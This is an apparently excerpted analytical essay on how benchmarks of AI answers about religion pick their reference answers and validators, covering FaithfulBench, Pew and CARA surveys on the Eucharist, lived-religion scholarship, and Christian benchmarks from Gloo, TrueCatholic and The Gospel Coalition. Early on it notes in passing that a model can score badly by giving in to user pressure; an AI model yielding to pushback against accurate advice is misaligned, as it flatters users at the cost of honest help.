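FaithfulBench scores the advice an AI gives, not how accurately it describes a religion. None of its scenarios includes a question about doctrine, and an accurate statement of doctrine can score poorly. In the scenario about the dying father, the judges' instructions cap the score at 0 for a bare reply that "the Church forbids euthanasia—ask your priest". The first half of that reply correctly describes Catholic teaching, but the reply loses marks because it leaves the user without practical help or company.

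Another scenario involves a Muslim whose weekly work meeting clashes with Friday prayers. A model called Inkling correctly explained that the Friday prayer is a separate obligation that Muslims perform together, then told the user that "only you can decide" whether missing it was acceptable. The two judges scored the response −1 and −0.5. A tester grading only the description of Islam would have passed the explanation but looked more closely at "only you can decide", which is advice if it means that the user is free to choose but misdescribes Islam if it means that the religion leaves the matter open.

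A model could therefore do well on FaithfulBench without being able to describe the religions in it, or do badly despite knowing them well because it gives in to pressure. The benchmark is still useful for studying reference answers, because the researchers explained why they chose each text.

### Choosing one text for a whole tradition

Catholicism was among the easier cases. Bishops drafted the Catechism, and Pope John Paul II issued it in 1992 as a reliable norm for teaching the faith. Its 2,865 paragraphs are numbered, so a tester can cite one for each scenario and anyone can look it up. Many of the paragraphs refer in turn to scripture, councils or earlier popes. No other religion in the benchmark has a comparable summary from a central authority.

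The Catechism is not enough by itself. The benchmark's documentation describes it as a norm rather than a spiritual director, and takes the pastoral tone from other works, including the *Spiritual Exercises* of Ignatius of Loyola and the writings of Francis de Sales. The scenario about the dying father also relies on *Samaritanus Bonus*, a Vatican letter on the care of the dying published in 2020, long after the Catechism. The judges must follow the instructions for each scenario, while the main text mostly records where the scenario came from. Anyone who wants to know what standard a model met therefore has to read those instructions. A language model drafted them under the researchers' direction, and reviewers have so far audited them for only three of the traditions.

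For Judaism, the researchers chose Mesillat Yesharim ("The Path of the Upright"), a 1738 ethical work by Moshe Ḥaim Luzzatto that teaches a progression of virtues from watchfulness to holiness. They describe it as the most widely studied work of its kind among Jews around the world. They rejected the obvious choice, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law called the Shulḥan Arukh, because rabbis read it together with later commentaries and responsa (rabbis' written answers to legal questions), so the code alone could give a wrong verdict. Using it would also turn every dilemma into a legal question. When a scenario does depend on law, the judges' instructions cite legal authorities, and where those authorities disagree, the benchmark refers the user to their own rabbi.

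This is a sensible choice for advice about envy or a broken friendship, but it would be a poor one for description. Someone who asks what Jews do in the week after a parent's funeral, or why an observant family has two sets of dishes, needs the law and customs that Luzzatto took for granted. Many Reform and secular Jews live by neither book, so a test based on either would mark an accurate account of their lives as wrong or leave it out.

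For Buddhism and Taoism, the researchers looked for texts that the different branches share. Versions of the Dhammapada, a collection of 423 verses on conduct and training the mind, survive in several Buddhist traditions. But a shared text contains little about what the branches don't share. For example, millions of Buddhists in East Asia hope to be reborn in the Pure Land of the Buddha Amitābha, who doesn't appear in the Dhammapada. The researchers added other sources to fill such gaps. Protestants share a Bible but disagree about how to read it, so for them the benchmark uses only questions on which seven Protestant traditions gave the same advice.

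Kadous and colleagues suggest that Catholicism and Sunni Islam scored lowest in the unstated condition because they more often demand something that a secular counsellor would not. They have not yet tested this explanation, and the choice of texts may also have affected the scores. The main text for Catholicism is a book of official teaching, while the main text for Eastern Christianity consists of stories of monks giving advice in the desert. If the researchers had used Francis de Sales for Catholicism and the Shulḥan Arukh for Judaism, the order might have been different. The Sunni result casts some doubt on this. Sunni Islam had the lowest score even though its text, Riyāḍ al-Ṣāliḥīn, is a thirteenth-century collection of Qur'anic verses and sayings of the Prophet about character and conduct, closer in kind to Luzzatto's book than to a legal code. The researchers acknowledge that their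 Sunni instructions may simply be stricter than their Eastern Christian ones. With one main text per tradition, nobody can yet tell whether a low score reflects a strict religion or strict marking.

### Surveys of adherents

A survey provides a reference answer by counting responses. If most Catholics in a representative sample believe something, "most Catholics believe it" is correct. This fills the biggest gap in the texts, which is what members actually believe, but the count depends on how the pollster words the question.

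The best-known example concerns Communion. In *Just one-third of U.S. Catholics agree with their church* (2019), Gregory Smith reported on a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked people what they personally believed about the bread and wine, regardless of official teaching. Given two answers, only 31% of Catholics chose that during Mass the bread and wine "actually become the body and blood of Jesus Christ", and 69% chose that they "are symbols of the body and blood of Jesus Christ".

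The Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate (CARA), a Catholic research centre at Georgetown University, ran its own survey in the summer of 2022. *Eucharist Beliefs* (Gray, 2023) reported that 64% of Catholics believed in the Real Presence, the Church's term for Christ being truly present in what still looks like bread and wine. That is twice Pew's figure, but it comes from more than one question. CARA asked the same 1,031 people about their belief in three ways, and the answers varied widely.

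| Survey | How the pollster asked | Share accepting the teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2019 | Choose "actually become" or "symbols" | 31% |
| CARA, 2022 | Say in your own words what happens to the bread and wine | 35% |
| CARA, 2022 | Choose "truly present", "only symbolically present" or neither | 44% |
| CARA, 2022 | Is Jesus "truly present"? Yes, no or don't know | 57% |
| CARA, 2022 | Accepted it in at least one of the three CARA questions | 64% |
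| CARA, 2022 | Accepted it in all three CARA questions | 25% |

CARA objects that a good Catholic could have chosen either of Pew's answers, because in Church teaching the changed bread and wine still work as symbols. The US bishops say they "are not merely symbols". CARA's director, the Jesuit priest Tom Gaunt, told The Washington Times (2024) that both of Pew's answers were "partially correct". The written answers partly support him. About 9% of CARA's sample expressed belief in their own words, often with a phrase such as "they become the body and blood of Christ", but did not choose "truly present" from the list.

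CARA's 64% also has a weakness, because one sign of belief was usually enough for CARA to count someone as a believer. About 12% of the sample wrote something neutral, chose "only symbolically present" from the list, and then answered yes when asked directly whether Jesus was truly present. CARA counted them all as believers. It also counted a person who wrote "I was taught that they are transformed", though what the person was taught may not be what they believe.

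Survey questions that invite a yes tend to get one. In 2008 a national election survey asked American Christians whether the bread and wine become Christ's body and blood or "that does not happen". Gray notes that 74% of Catholics said they become Christ's body and blood, but so did 59% of Protestants, many of whose churches teach the opposite. A tester who used that survey would have to mark the statement "Most American Protestants believe that the bread and wine become Christ's body and blood" as correct.

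Both surveys also made people choose one view or the other. Natalie Lindemann, a researcher at William Paterson University, instead asked 860 Catholics how certain they were, according to The Catholic Herald's *US study links traditional Catholic practices to stronger belief among American Catholics*. Of these, 31% were certain of the Real Presence and nearly a quarter were certain that the Eucharist is only a symbol. The rest, more than four in ten, were somewhere in between, which Pew's question did not offer as an answer.

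Gregory Smith defended Pew's question in *Understanding US Catholics’ belief in the Eucharist* (2019), for Religion News Service. Pew had avoided theological terms so that ordinary Catholics could understand the choice, and a 1994 poll with similar wording had also found that about one in three accepted the Church's teaching. He warned that comparing surveys with different wording could not show whether belief had changed. The same is true of CARA's survey, so the gap between Pew's 31% in 2019 and CARA's 64% in 2022 is not evidence that American Catholics became more orthodox.

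### Five answers about Communion

The table below shows how a tester would mark five possible chatbot answers, depending on where the reference answer came from. The CARA column uses the centre's main figure of 64%.

| Chatbot's answer | Catechism | Pew, 2019 | CARA, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Catholic Church teaches that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ." | Correct | Can't settle it | Can't settle it |
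| "Most American Catholics believe that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ." | Can't settle it | Wrong (31%) | Correct (64%) |
| "Most American Catholics see the bread and wine only as symbols." | Can't settle it | Correct (69%) | Wrong (at most 36%) |
| "Most American Catholics know the Church's teaching on this and reject it." | Can't settle it | Wrong (22%) | Wrong (9%) |
| "American Catholics who go to Mass every week are more likely than others to believe it." | Can't settle it | Correct | Correct |

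Surveys can't settle what the Church teaches, because many Catholics don't know. When CARA asked Catholics what the Church teaches about the Eucharist, 51% picked the answer that the bread and wine are only symbols. A tester who used the majority view as the reference answer would mark a correct description of the teaching wrong.

The same ignorance explains the answer about rejecting the teaching. Gaunt accused Pew of confusing lack of knowledge with disagreement. That is a fair complaint about Pew's headline, which said that only a third of Catholics "agree with their church", but it is less fair to the survey, because Pew also asked people what they thought the Church taught. Pew found that 43% of Catholics saw the bread and wine as symbols and believed that the Church did too, so they thought they were agreeing with it.

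The answer about weekly Mass-goers is the safest of the survey-based ones, because a majority of them accepted the teaching in both surveys. The figure was 63% in Pew's survey and 95% in CARA's, so wording still matters a great deal. Using weekly Mass-goers also means choosing whom to count. Both surveys included anyone who identified as Catholic, and 35% of CARA's sample rarely or never went to Mass. A bishop might reasonably want the reference answer to come from people who practise the religion, but a lapsed Catholic might reply that she is still a Catholic.

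A survey can also change what it measures. The 2019 result prompted the US bishops to start a three-year campaign in 2022 to draw Catholics back to Sunday Mass, according to Religion News Service's *New Pew report reveals challenges for Catholic evangelization* (2025). Pew did not repeat the question about the bread and wine in its 2025 survey, so a tester has no current figure for it.

### Observed practice

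Taking the reference answer from texts or belief surveys assumes that a religion consists mainly of statements people accept. Since the 1990s, scholars of "lived religion" have argued that this misdescribes most religious people. They study what people do, such as keeping an altar at home, cooking for a feast or lighting a candle for a sick relative. The American historian Robert Orsi (2003), in *Is the Study of Lived Religion Irrelevant to the World*, argued that there is "no religion that people have not taken up in their hands".

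Orsi applied this to the public debate about Islam after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some people insisted that the Qur'an did not endorse violence, and others that it did. Orsi thought both sides made the mistake of expecting the text to settle the matter apart from how anyone had read or used it. To understand a particular Muslim's Islam, he would ask about her friends and relatives, the stories they had told her, and her place at work or school. A chatbot that answers "What does Islam say about violence?" with a list of verses makes the same mistake, whichever verses it picks.

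The sociologist Nancy Ammerman found something similar among American churchgoers in the 1990s. She called many of them "Golden Rule Christians" because they judged their faith by whether they treated other people well, more than by strict adherence to doctrine. A chatbot that described them by their church's creed might describe the creed accurately but miss what they thought being a Christian meant. Meredith McGuire, another sociologist, likewise wanted research to start from individuals' everyday practices, which often differ from the religion their leaders prescribe.

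The Catholic figures on practice fit this argument. The Catechism requires Catholics to confess serious sins at least once a year. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 47% of US Catholics never go to confession and that only 13% pray daily, attend Mass weekly and confess at least yearly. When CARA asked what mattered to people's sense of being Catholic, 60% rated helping those in need as very important, compared with 56% for receiving Communion and 31% for confession. These figures are self-reported, and an observer in a parish might find something different. Even so, "Catholics go to confession every year" is wrong as a description of American Catholics, though it is close to what their Church requires.

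To get a reference answer from practice, a tester needs someone to spend time with the community, watch, and ask people what they are doing and why. This is slow, and the result may hold only for one place. Orsi's best-known book is about a single Italian parish in New York and its annual festival of the Madonna. A friend, a political scientist, objected that such work might explain a handful of people but could not be generalised. Orsi replied that it shows which doctrines and rituals people turn to when their lives go wrong, which a list of official beliefs would not. That is a good reason to consult such studies, but a tester still can't infer from one parish in Harlem what Catholics do in Manila.

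Scholars of practice have also left things out. Ammerman (2016), in *Lived Religion as an Emerging Field*, reviewed 64 articles and found that 59 dealt mainly or only with ordinary people rather than clergy and other leaders. Fifty dealt mainly or only with activities outside religious institutions, and 25 explicitly set belief aside. The research also covered a limited range of countries and religions. She argued that by ignoring what happens in churches and temples, researchers were excluding much of what people do. A reference answer built from this literature might cover gardening and healing in detail but omit Sunday Mass.

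Practice can't establish what a religion requires either. A Catholic who never confesses may still think she ought to, and an observer who concluded that confession was optional would be wrong about her. Orsi counted theology as one of the things people do and wanted people's own accounts of what they were doing to be part of the record, so he didn't want scholars to replace ideas with practices. Ammerman made the same point in an interview with Boston College's Boisi Center, describing the original aim as paying attention "not just to what people believe but what they do".

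### Scholarship

A tester can also take the reference answer from an encyclopedia, a textbook or a panel of academics. A good scholar has read the texts, the surveys and the studies of practice, and can explain how they fit together. Only scholarship can settle some questions, such as when Catholics began to use the word "transubstantiation". Scholarship can also correct the texts. For Taoism, the FaithfulBench researchers drew on translations of the Tao Te Ching that use manuscripts archaeologists recovered from Chinese tombs in 1973 and 1993.

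However, scholars have sometimes used their own categories to rank people. Orsi described how early American scholars of religion placed religions on a scale from primitive to modern. In 1905 the sociologist Frederick Davenport wrote that religious revivals had "primitive traits which need elimination or modification". According to the historian David Chidester, Europeans in southern Africa claimed that peoples whose land they wanted had no religion, then decided under British rule that the same peoples had possessed a primitive one. A tester in 1905 who took her reference answers from leading experts would have marked these descriptions correct.

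Modern scholars would reject them, but the field can still overlook people. Ammerman recalls that sociologists spent years counting how many people went to church or believed the Bible was literally true. Women, immigrants and scholars from former colonies then pointed out how much religion this missed. A reference answer from a textbook of that period would have contained few outright errors, but it would have left out what the sociologists had not thought to ask about. A tester can't find that gap by checking the textbook's facts.

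The secular part of FaithfulBench shows how much a scholar's selection can matter when there is no scripture or institution. The researchers organised the scenarios around fourteen lasting questions, such as grief and justice, and drew on a range of Western thinkers, because choosing one book would have favoured one school of philosophy. They acknowledge leaving out pragmatism, feminist ethics and John Rawls, probably the most influential political philosopher of the twentieth century. Secular people have no institution that could object to this selection, and few of them would recognise it as a statement of what they believe.

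A scholar's answer can also repeat the faults of its sources. A textbook that gives 31% as the share of Catholics who believe in the Real Presence relies on Pew's wording of the question as well as its number. A tester who uses scholarship should therefore trace each claim to the text, survey or fieldwork behind it, and match the source to the wording of the answer. She should check "the Church teaches" against the Catechism, "most Catholics believe" against a survey, and "Catholics usually do" against a study of practice.

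### The same models under two standards

Two versions of a benchmark from Gloo, an American company that makes technology for churches, show how far a change of standard can move a score. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, April 2026) compares the results of 20 models on both versions of this Flourishing AI Benchmark. Both use the same 807 questions about seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. The general version rewards replies that people of many outlooks could accept. In the Christian version, AI judges play the part of Christian experts and look for biblical grounding and theological coherence.

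The average score fell from 78 out of 100 on the general version to 61 on the Christian one, and every model lost between 10 and 22 points. The average for health dropped from 80 to 75, while faith dropped from 79 to 48. The ranking also changed. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first on the general version with 85 points but for eighth on the Christian one with 63. A Qwen model that scored 83 on the general version came first on the Christian one with 70.

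In one of the paper's examples, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical reply describes forgiveness as a way to heal and suggests keeping a journal and talking to a therapist. It scores well on the general version and badly on the Christian one, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping and doesn't mention God. A reply that scores well on the Christian version cites the Letter to the Ephesians, where Christians are told to forgive as God forgave them, and suggests praying and perhaps talking to a pastor.

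Neither reply describes Christianity wrongly. The user didn't ask what Christians believe about forgiveness, and the first reply makes no claim about it. Skytland and colleagues report that scores on factual questions stayed high and that the losses came from the open-ended ones. So the 17 points measure how often the models leave Christian reasoning out of advice when nobody has asked for it, not how much they get wrong about Christianity.

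The researchers interpret the drop as evidence that the models have a secular outlook of their own, which they call "Procedural Secularism". The forgiveness example fits that reading. But scores can also be expected to drop whenever judges start to require something the question didn't mention. A Buddhist version of the marking scheme would probably lower the scores too, and without one it is hard to tell how much of the 17 points is specific to Christianity.

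The Christian standard is also one of several accounts of the religion. Its designers drew on scripture, the historic creeds and moral teaching that the major Christian traditions share, and avoided disputes between denominations. If they had started from Ammerman's Golden Rule Christians, the reply about healing and journals might have lost fewer marks.

### Counting mentions of religion

Two of CEFE-AI's tests don't need an account of any religion. In the first, 27 models answered 150 everyday questions, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?", and an answer got full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* that they chose this lenient standard deliberately, to avoid ruling on contested doctrine or favouring one religion over another.

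The researchers still needed a standard for when religion ought to come up, and they took it from their survey of 1,125 American adults. The survey covered 343 questions, and they kept the 150 on which the models' behaviour differed most from what respondents expected. This selection makes the benchmark good for comparing models and tracking whether they change. But the low scores don't show how often models omit religion in general, because the researchers removed the questions on which the models and the public were closest.

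Within those 150 questions, models mention religion more readily when asked about death or the meaning of life than when asked about grief, marriage or addiction. The researchers point out that many people rely on religion most in these practical troubles. A model that never suggests a priest or an imam to a grieving person gives an incomplete picture of where people find help, even if each sentence in its reply is true.

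Accuracy doesn't affect the score. If a chatbot told the user with the troubled marriage that a Catholic priest can dissolve any marriage on request, the answer would get full marks despite being false. A tip to try ten minutes of meditation for stress might also get full marks, because the marking scheme counts meditation as a religious practice, although nothing in the tip came from a religion. Training a model to score well could therefore make it bring up religion more often but describe it less accurately.

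### Comparing advice on conversion

The other test is the consortium's conversion study, which measures whether models treat religions evenly. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) sent 20 models messages from a simulated user who had always belonged to one religion and now felt drawn to another. They used 14 categories, including atheist and agnostic. The user could move from any category to any of the other 13, which makes 182 possible conversions and 3,640 replies across the 20 models. An AI judge rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

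The researchers then compared the average rating for joining a religion with the average for leaving it. If a model's replies averaged 5 for becoming Catholic and 3 for leaving Catholicism (invented numbers), the gap would be 2. A model that encouraged every change equally, or urged caution every time, would have no gap. All 20 models had gaps. On average they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavoured atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven. The religions involved accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings, roughly twice as much as the choice of model.

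This is good evidence of slant, which is hard to detect in a single reply. The researchers could find the slant without deciding what any of the groups believes.

The researchers did have to decide which groups to include. Five of the 14 categories are Christian if Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses count as Christians, as both groups say they are. The researchers list both under minority religions. Islam has two categories, while Hinduism, Buddhism and Judaism have one each, so the test wouldn't reveal if a model treated Orthodox and Reform Judaism very differently.

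An even score also doesn't mean that the descriptions are right. A model could give everyone the same vague encouragement and misdescribe all 14 groups. Accurate replies can also produce an uneven score. A reply to someone leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses should probably mention that relatives who stay may cut off contact, and a judge might rate that warning as discouraging. Someone leaving a liberal Protestant church usually faces no such risk, so an equally accurate reply would sound warmer. For reasons like this, Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the gaps bias. They note that some religions don't accept new members, and that a discouraging reply to a would-be convert may just reflect that.

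Some of the replies contain claims that a test of fidelity would have to examine. Gemini 3.1 Pro described moving from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith as "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". A Bahá'í might well agree, because Bahá'ís believe that the world's major religions come from the same God, but a Hindu whose daughter was about to convert might not. The judge rated only how much the reply encouraged the change.

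## Choosing the people who check the answers

A text or a survey can supply a reference answer, but somebody still has to approve it and judge replies it doesn't fully cover. These validators know things that no text or survey contains. They also have their own interests, so a tester has to decide who should check which questions.

### What each kind of validator knows

Clergy know what their institution teaches and requires, including points that outsiders often get wrong. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) reports that Rabbi Daniel Feldman of Yeshiva University told a summit in Athens he was weary of people thinking kosher food is food a rabbi has blessed. Under Jewish law, food is kosher because of its ingredients and preparation, so a rabbi can settle this question. But clergy represent the institution, so they have a reason to describe the religion as it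 ought to be, and they hear most from the members who come to them. A tester should let them decide questions about official teaching and religious law, but not about what members actually do.

Lay adherents know what it is like to live in the religion. A Muslim who has fasted every Ramadan since she was twelve can say whether a description of the month matches her experience, and whether it has too much about hunger and too little about the evening meals. She can speak only for herself, so a tester needs many lay adherents. Volunteers will probably be more devout than average, and they may want their neighbours to think well of them. Lay adherents should decide what practices mean to the people who keep them.

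A scholar who belongs to the religion can explain how its texts, rulings and branches fit together, but may have a job to protect. In 1979 the Vatican withdrew Hans Küng's licence to teach Catholic theology after he questioned papal infallibility. A Catholic theologian who remembers this might hesitate to approve a sentence about how widely theologians disagree with Rome. Scholars from outside the religion don't run this risk, and they are the best judges of dates, sources and change over time. But they may favour their own theories, and a fieldworker who needs a group's permission to keep visiting may soften what she writes about it.

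Women, people from lower castes and other low-status members know how a rule affects the people it constrains. For example, in Orthodox Jewish law a husband has to grant the divorce document, and a wife whose husband refuses can't remarry. A rabbi can state the rule and the remedies available to a rabbinical court, but a woman who has waited ten years for the document can better judge the sentence "Rabbinical courts help such wives to obtain a divorce." She has an interest in reform, just as the rabbi has an interest in defending the courts. If her answer could damage her standing in the community, the tester should collect it privately and shouldn't recruit her through the rabbi.

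Recruiters should not assume that low-status members are all critics. Many Catholic women support an all-male priesthood, and a panel of only campaigners for women's ordination would misrepresent them. Low-status members should judge how a rule affects them and whether a complete answer has left them out.

### How far to trust former members

Former members know a religion from the inside and no longer have to protect it. Scholars of new religious movements such as the Unification Church and Scientology have argued for decades about how far to trust former members' accounts.

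Bryan Wilson, a sociologist at Oxford, was among those who most distrusted the accounts of people who had left a religion. He argued that people who leave need to justify having joined, and may do so by blaming former friends and presenting themselves as victims who escaped. As they repeat the account, it becomes what Wilson called an "atrocity story". In a 1994 essay, which the Church of Scientology has since reprinted, he concluded that neither a sociologist nor a court could readily treat such a person as a reliable witness.

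Some cases support him. In 1836 Maria Monk published a lurid account of murder and sexual abuse in a Montreal convent where she said she had been a nun. The book sold widely. A Protestant newspaper editor from New York then walked through the convent and found that the building didn't match her description.

Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, an Israeli psychologist, replied that in the disasters involving new religions, former members and hostile outsiders had been closer to the truth than the scholars. In June 1978 Deborah Layton, who had just escaped from the Peoples Temple settlement at Jonestown in Guyana, swore in an affidavit that its leader was rehearsing mass suicide. Five months later more than 900 people died there. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo carried out a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Two American scholars of new religions then flew to Japan at Aum's expense and told reporters that the group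 could not have made the gas.

The Canadian sociologist Stephen Kent applied Wilson's question about motives to scholars. In a 1998 article with Theresa Krebs, he described academics who had accepted travel, hospitality or fees from the groups they studied. Kent relied heavily on former members in his research, but compared what they told him with the groups' internal documents. His approach is better than Wilson's because Layton's and Monk's statements could both be checked, and a general rule about former members would have been wrong about one of them.

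The dispute was mostly about former members who speak out, and many don't. In the early 1980s the American sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial movements. About two thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten felt that the group had duped or brainwashed them. A tester who finds former members through a campaign group will therefore meet people who are angrier than most former members.

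Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, argued for comparing several kinds of source. She listed five for new religions: the groups themselves, former members together with members' friends and relatives, organisations that collect information, the media, and academics. Her research on the Unification Church shows what comparison can add. Members said people joined because they had found the truth, while many critics blamed brainwashing. Barker followed up people who had attended introductory workshops in the London area in 1979 and found that about nine in ten never joined. Neither members nor former members could have learned this from their own experience, because all of them had joined.

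A former member should have a say on what the group taught her, what it required and what happened to her. These are mostly historical facts, and she may be the only source for those that current members have a reason to withhold. She has no special authority on what the faith means to those who stayed, or on what has changed since she left. If she left the Jehovah's Witnesses in 1990, she can't say from experience how they handled blood transfusions in 2010.

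### Hindus, Indologists and Dalits in California

In 2005 and 2006, California's State Board of Education reviewed ancient history textbooks for sixth-graders (aged eleven or twelve) and had to choose among validators who contradicted each other. Two Hindu organisations, the Vedic Foundation and the Hindu Education Foundation, asked for changes to the chapters on India.

One book said of ancient India that "Men had many more rights than women." The Hindu Education Foundation wanted it to say that men had different duties and rights from women, and that many women were among the sages to whom the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, were revealed. Other proposed edits softened or removed passages about caste, or disputed that speakers of Indo-Aryan languages had migrated into India. Some described Hinduism as having one God in many forms rather than many gods.

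A historian advising the state supported most of the edits. Michael Witzel, a professor of Sanskrit at Harvard, then sent the board a letter, signed by about fifty academics, that protested the edits and linked them to Hindu nationalist politics in India. The board brought in Witzel and two other scholars as reviewers, but in December 2005 its advisory commission still sided with the Hindu organisations on many points.

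Groups of Dalits, whom other Hindus used to call untouchables, also objected. They told the board that the edits would hide their history from schoolchildren. In March 2006 the board rejected most of the contested changes. The Hindu American Foundation sued, and in September a judge ruled that the board had not properly adopted its review procedures, but let the textbooks stand.

All the parties had interests, so a board that accepted only disinterested validators would have had nobody to ask. The Hindu organisations wanted Hindu children to feel proud in class, and critics pointed to the organisations' links with the nationalist movement. Witzel had argued publicly for years with nationalist writers about the ancient migrations. One of the Dalit groups, the Dalit Freedom Network, had a Christian president, which made Hindu organisations suspect a missionary motive.

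Different people could have checked different edits. The migrations and the legal rights of women in ancient India are historical questions, and being Hindu today gives nobody special authority on them. Whether Hindus worship many gods, or one God in many forms, is a question about belief. Hindu organisations had a much stronger claim to authority there, although Hindus disagree about it too. The Hindu American Foundation also complained that the books treated Hinduism more harshly than other religions. A reader could check that by comparing the chapters, without knowing any Sanskrit.

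Caste is the hardest of these topics because people have disagreed about whether it belongs to Hinduism. In 1936 B. R. Ambedkar, a Dalit lawyer who later led the drafting of India's constitution, argued that caste rested on Hindu scripture. Mohandas Gandhi, who came from a merchant caste, replied that caste had nothing to do with religion. In 1956 Ambedkar converted to Buddhism with several hundred thousand followers. A panel of only practising Hindus could include Gandhi's view but would exclude Ambedkar and everyone who followed him into Buddhism. A panel checking answers about caste needs Dalits, including some who have left Hinduism.

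### A Catholic index made by one of its contestants

The makers of current religious benchmarks have consulted a much narrower range of people. TrueCatholic's *How faithful is your AI to Catholic teaching?* (2026) presents the Catholic Faithfulness Index, which ranks six AI models on fifty questions. TrueCatholic's own model came first, with a perfect 5.00 on every question. The next best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 3.00.

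The company's product is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a 2,700-line charter of Catholic doctrine. Without the charter, the same model scored 2.56. The general-purpose models received no such instructions, so the ranking mostly measures what the charter adds.

TrueCatholic discloses the conflict of interest and has published its questions and scoring rules so that anyone can rerun the test. But a rerun would still rely on the company's original choice of validators. Unnamed "practicing Catholics" wrote the questions and scoring rules, and an AI model graded the replies. In February 2026 the company was still seeking a review by clergy.

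Models also lose marks under the rubric for "neutrality". If someone asks whether the Eucharist is really the body of Christ, a model is penalised for replying that "Catholics believe it is, but other Christians see it differently." A historian would accept that sentence as an accurate description of both groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the charter scored 3.64 before such penalties, which lowered its score by more than a full point.

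The table lists five subjects that the index covers and suggests who should check the answers.

| Subject of the question | Who should check the answer |
|---|---|
| Whether the Eucharist is really Christ's body and blood | A priest or theologian, on what the Church teaches |
| Who wrote the Gospels | Historians of early Christianity; a theologian, on the Church's own position |
| Why women can't be priests | A theologian, on the Church's reasons; Catholic women who accept the rule and some who don't, on whether the answer represents them fairly |
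| Whether a divorced and remarried Catholic is going to hell | A canon lawyer, on the rules; remarried Catholics, on whether the reply would help |
| How someone whom a priest abused can trust the Church | Survivors, including some who have left the Church, and people who counsel them |

Practising Catholics are a reasonable choice for parts of this list, but relying only on them for the question about abuse excludes everyone who left the Church because of it.

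A second company has graded its own work. Gloo, which makes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, announced that models it had trained on Christian material scored more than 30 points higher on faith than the others. Gloo has invited psychologists, philosophers and theologians to refine the benchmark, which could help if some of them are independent of the company.

### Seven scholars for seven questions

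The 2025 edition of The Gospel Coalition's AI Christian Benchmark tested seven AI platforms, none of them the Coalition's own. The test used seven of the questions about Christianity that people had most often typed into Google, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" Seven scholars edited the rubrics and graded the replies by hand.

The Gospel Coalition calls the seven scholars a diverse group and publishes their biographies. Five teach at least part-time at Protestant colleges or seminaries. Another leads Tyndale House, a centre for biblical research in Cambridge, and the seventh is books editor of Mere Orthodoxy, a Protestant magazine. Two of the seven are women. None of the biographies mentions a post at a Catholic or Orthodox institution.

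These scholars are well placed to judge what evangelicals believe about the resurrection, but their position is more awkward when a reply describes what other scholars think. The benchmark gives as a good example a DeepSeek R1 reply which said that believers consider the resurrection a fact and that many scholars consider it "highly probable". How many scholars think so, and which ones, is a factual question that historians who aren't Christians should help to check.

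The Gospel Coalition also recommends that AI companies answer questions about each religion according to "the consensus of its adherents". Its benchmark used seven experts in place of the adherents and didn't measure that consensus. The organisation running the test chose the experts.

The much larger 2026 edition, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026, French version), evaluated 46 models on theology, ethics, emotional attachment and knowledge of the Bible. Hand grading would be very slow at that scale, and in 2025 the organisation had said it planned to keep human-made rubrics but have AI models grade the replies. That plan would give the people who write the rubric even more influence, because no scholar would read each reply and notice what the rubric missed.

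In results from 2026, the average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5 when questions didn't mention Christianity and 3.9 when they included a phrase such as "in Christianity". Asking whether adultery is wrong if your spouse agrees to it is a request for advice, while asking whether it is wrong "in Christianity" is closer to a request for a description. The second score is therefore a better measure of how accurately an AI describes Christianity.

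Even the second score depends on which Christians set the standard. Graham and Noble report that models from Silicon Valley depart sharply from "Christian sexual ethics", as though there were only one version. The Episcopal Church has allowed same-sex couples to marry in its churches since 2015, and its clergy would write a different rubric than Southern Baptist clergy would.

### Reviewers who are also authors

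FaithfulBench, which scores advice to religious users, assigned one reviewer to each tradition. The reviewer reads the tradition's source document and guide, then reviews a sample of ten scenarios, checking each scenario's text, the user's attempts to push back, the instructions to the AI judges, and the judges' verdicts on real replies. The table shows the progress of the reviews when the researchers submitted the paper in September 2026.

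| Tradition | Scenarios | Reviewer | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni Islam | 140 | M. Waleed Kadous | Done, on 10 scenarios (7%) |
| Roman Catholicism | 76 | Walter Scheirer | Done, on 10 scenarios (13%) |
| Judaism | 48 | Daniel Slate | Done, on 10 scenarios (21%) |
| Protestantism | 36 | Alexander Arnold | Unfinished |
| Eastern Christianity | 106 | Benjamin Olsen | Unfinished |
| Buddhism | 52 | Benjamin Olsen | Unfinished |
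| Secular philosophy | 49 | Benjamin Olsen | Unfinished |
| Taoism | 48 | Benjamin Olsen | Unfinished |

All five reviewers also wrote the paper. Kadous and colleagues say so and call the process an audit by the team instead of an independent review. The reviewers do have relevant knowledge. Kadous studied the Islamic sciences for fifteen years with a well-known American scholar, and Slate spent many years in traditional Jewish academies in Israel and America.

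Slate's audit shows why sample size matters. It led to corrections in the Jewish guide and in the judges' instructions for four scenarios. The corrections hardly changed the average scores. But if those four scenarios were among the ten he sampled, the 38 he didn't sample probably contain mistakes too.

Olsen's assignment covers 255 of the benchmark's 555 scenarios. He is a Byzantine-rite Catholic, which makes him an insider to part of Eastern Christianity. Byzantine-rite Catholics share much of their worship with the Orthodox but accept the pope's authority. He has studied Buddhist and Taoist sources, but as an outsider to both traditions. David Wingate of CEFE-AI argued at a July 2026 webinar that experts from traditions such as Buddhism and Hinduism should speak for themselves, according to Wadsworth (2026), in *AI and Benchmarks*. If Wingate is right, the Buddhist scenarios need a Buddhist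 reviewer, and preferably one from each main branch.

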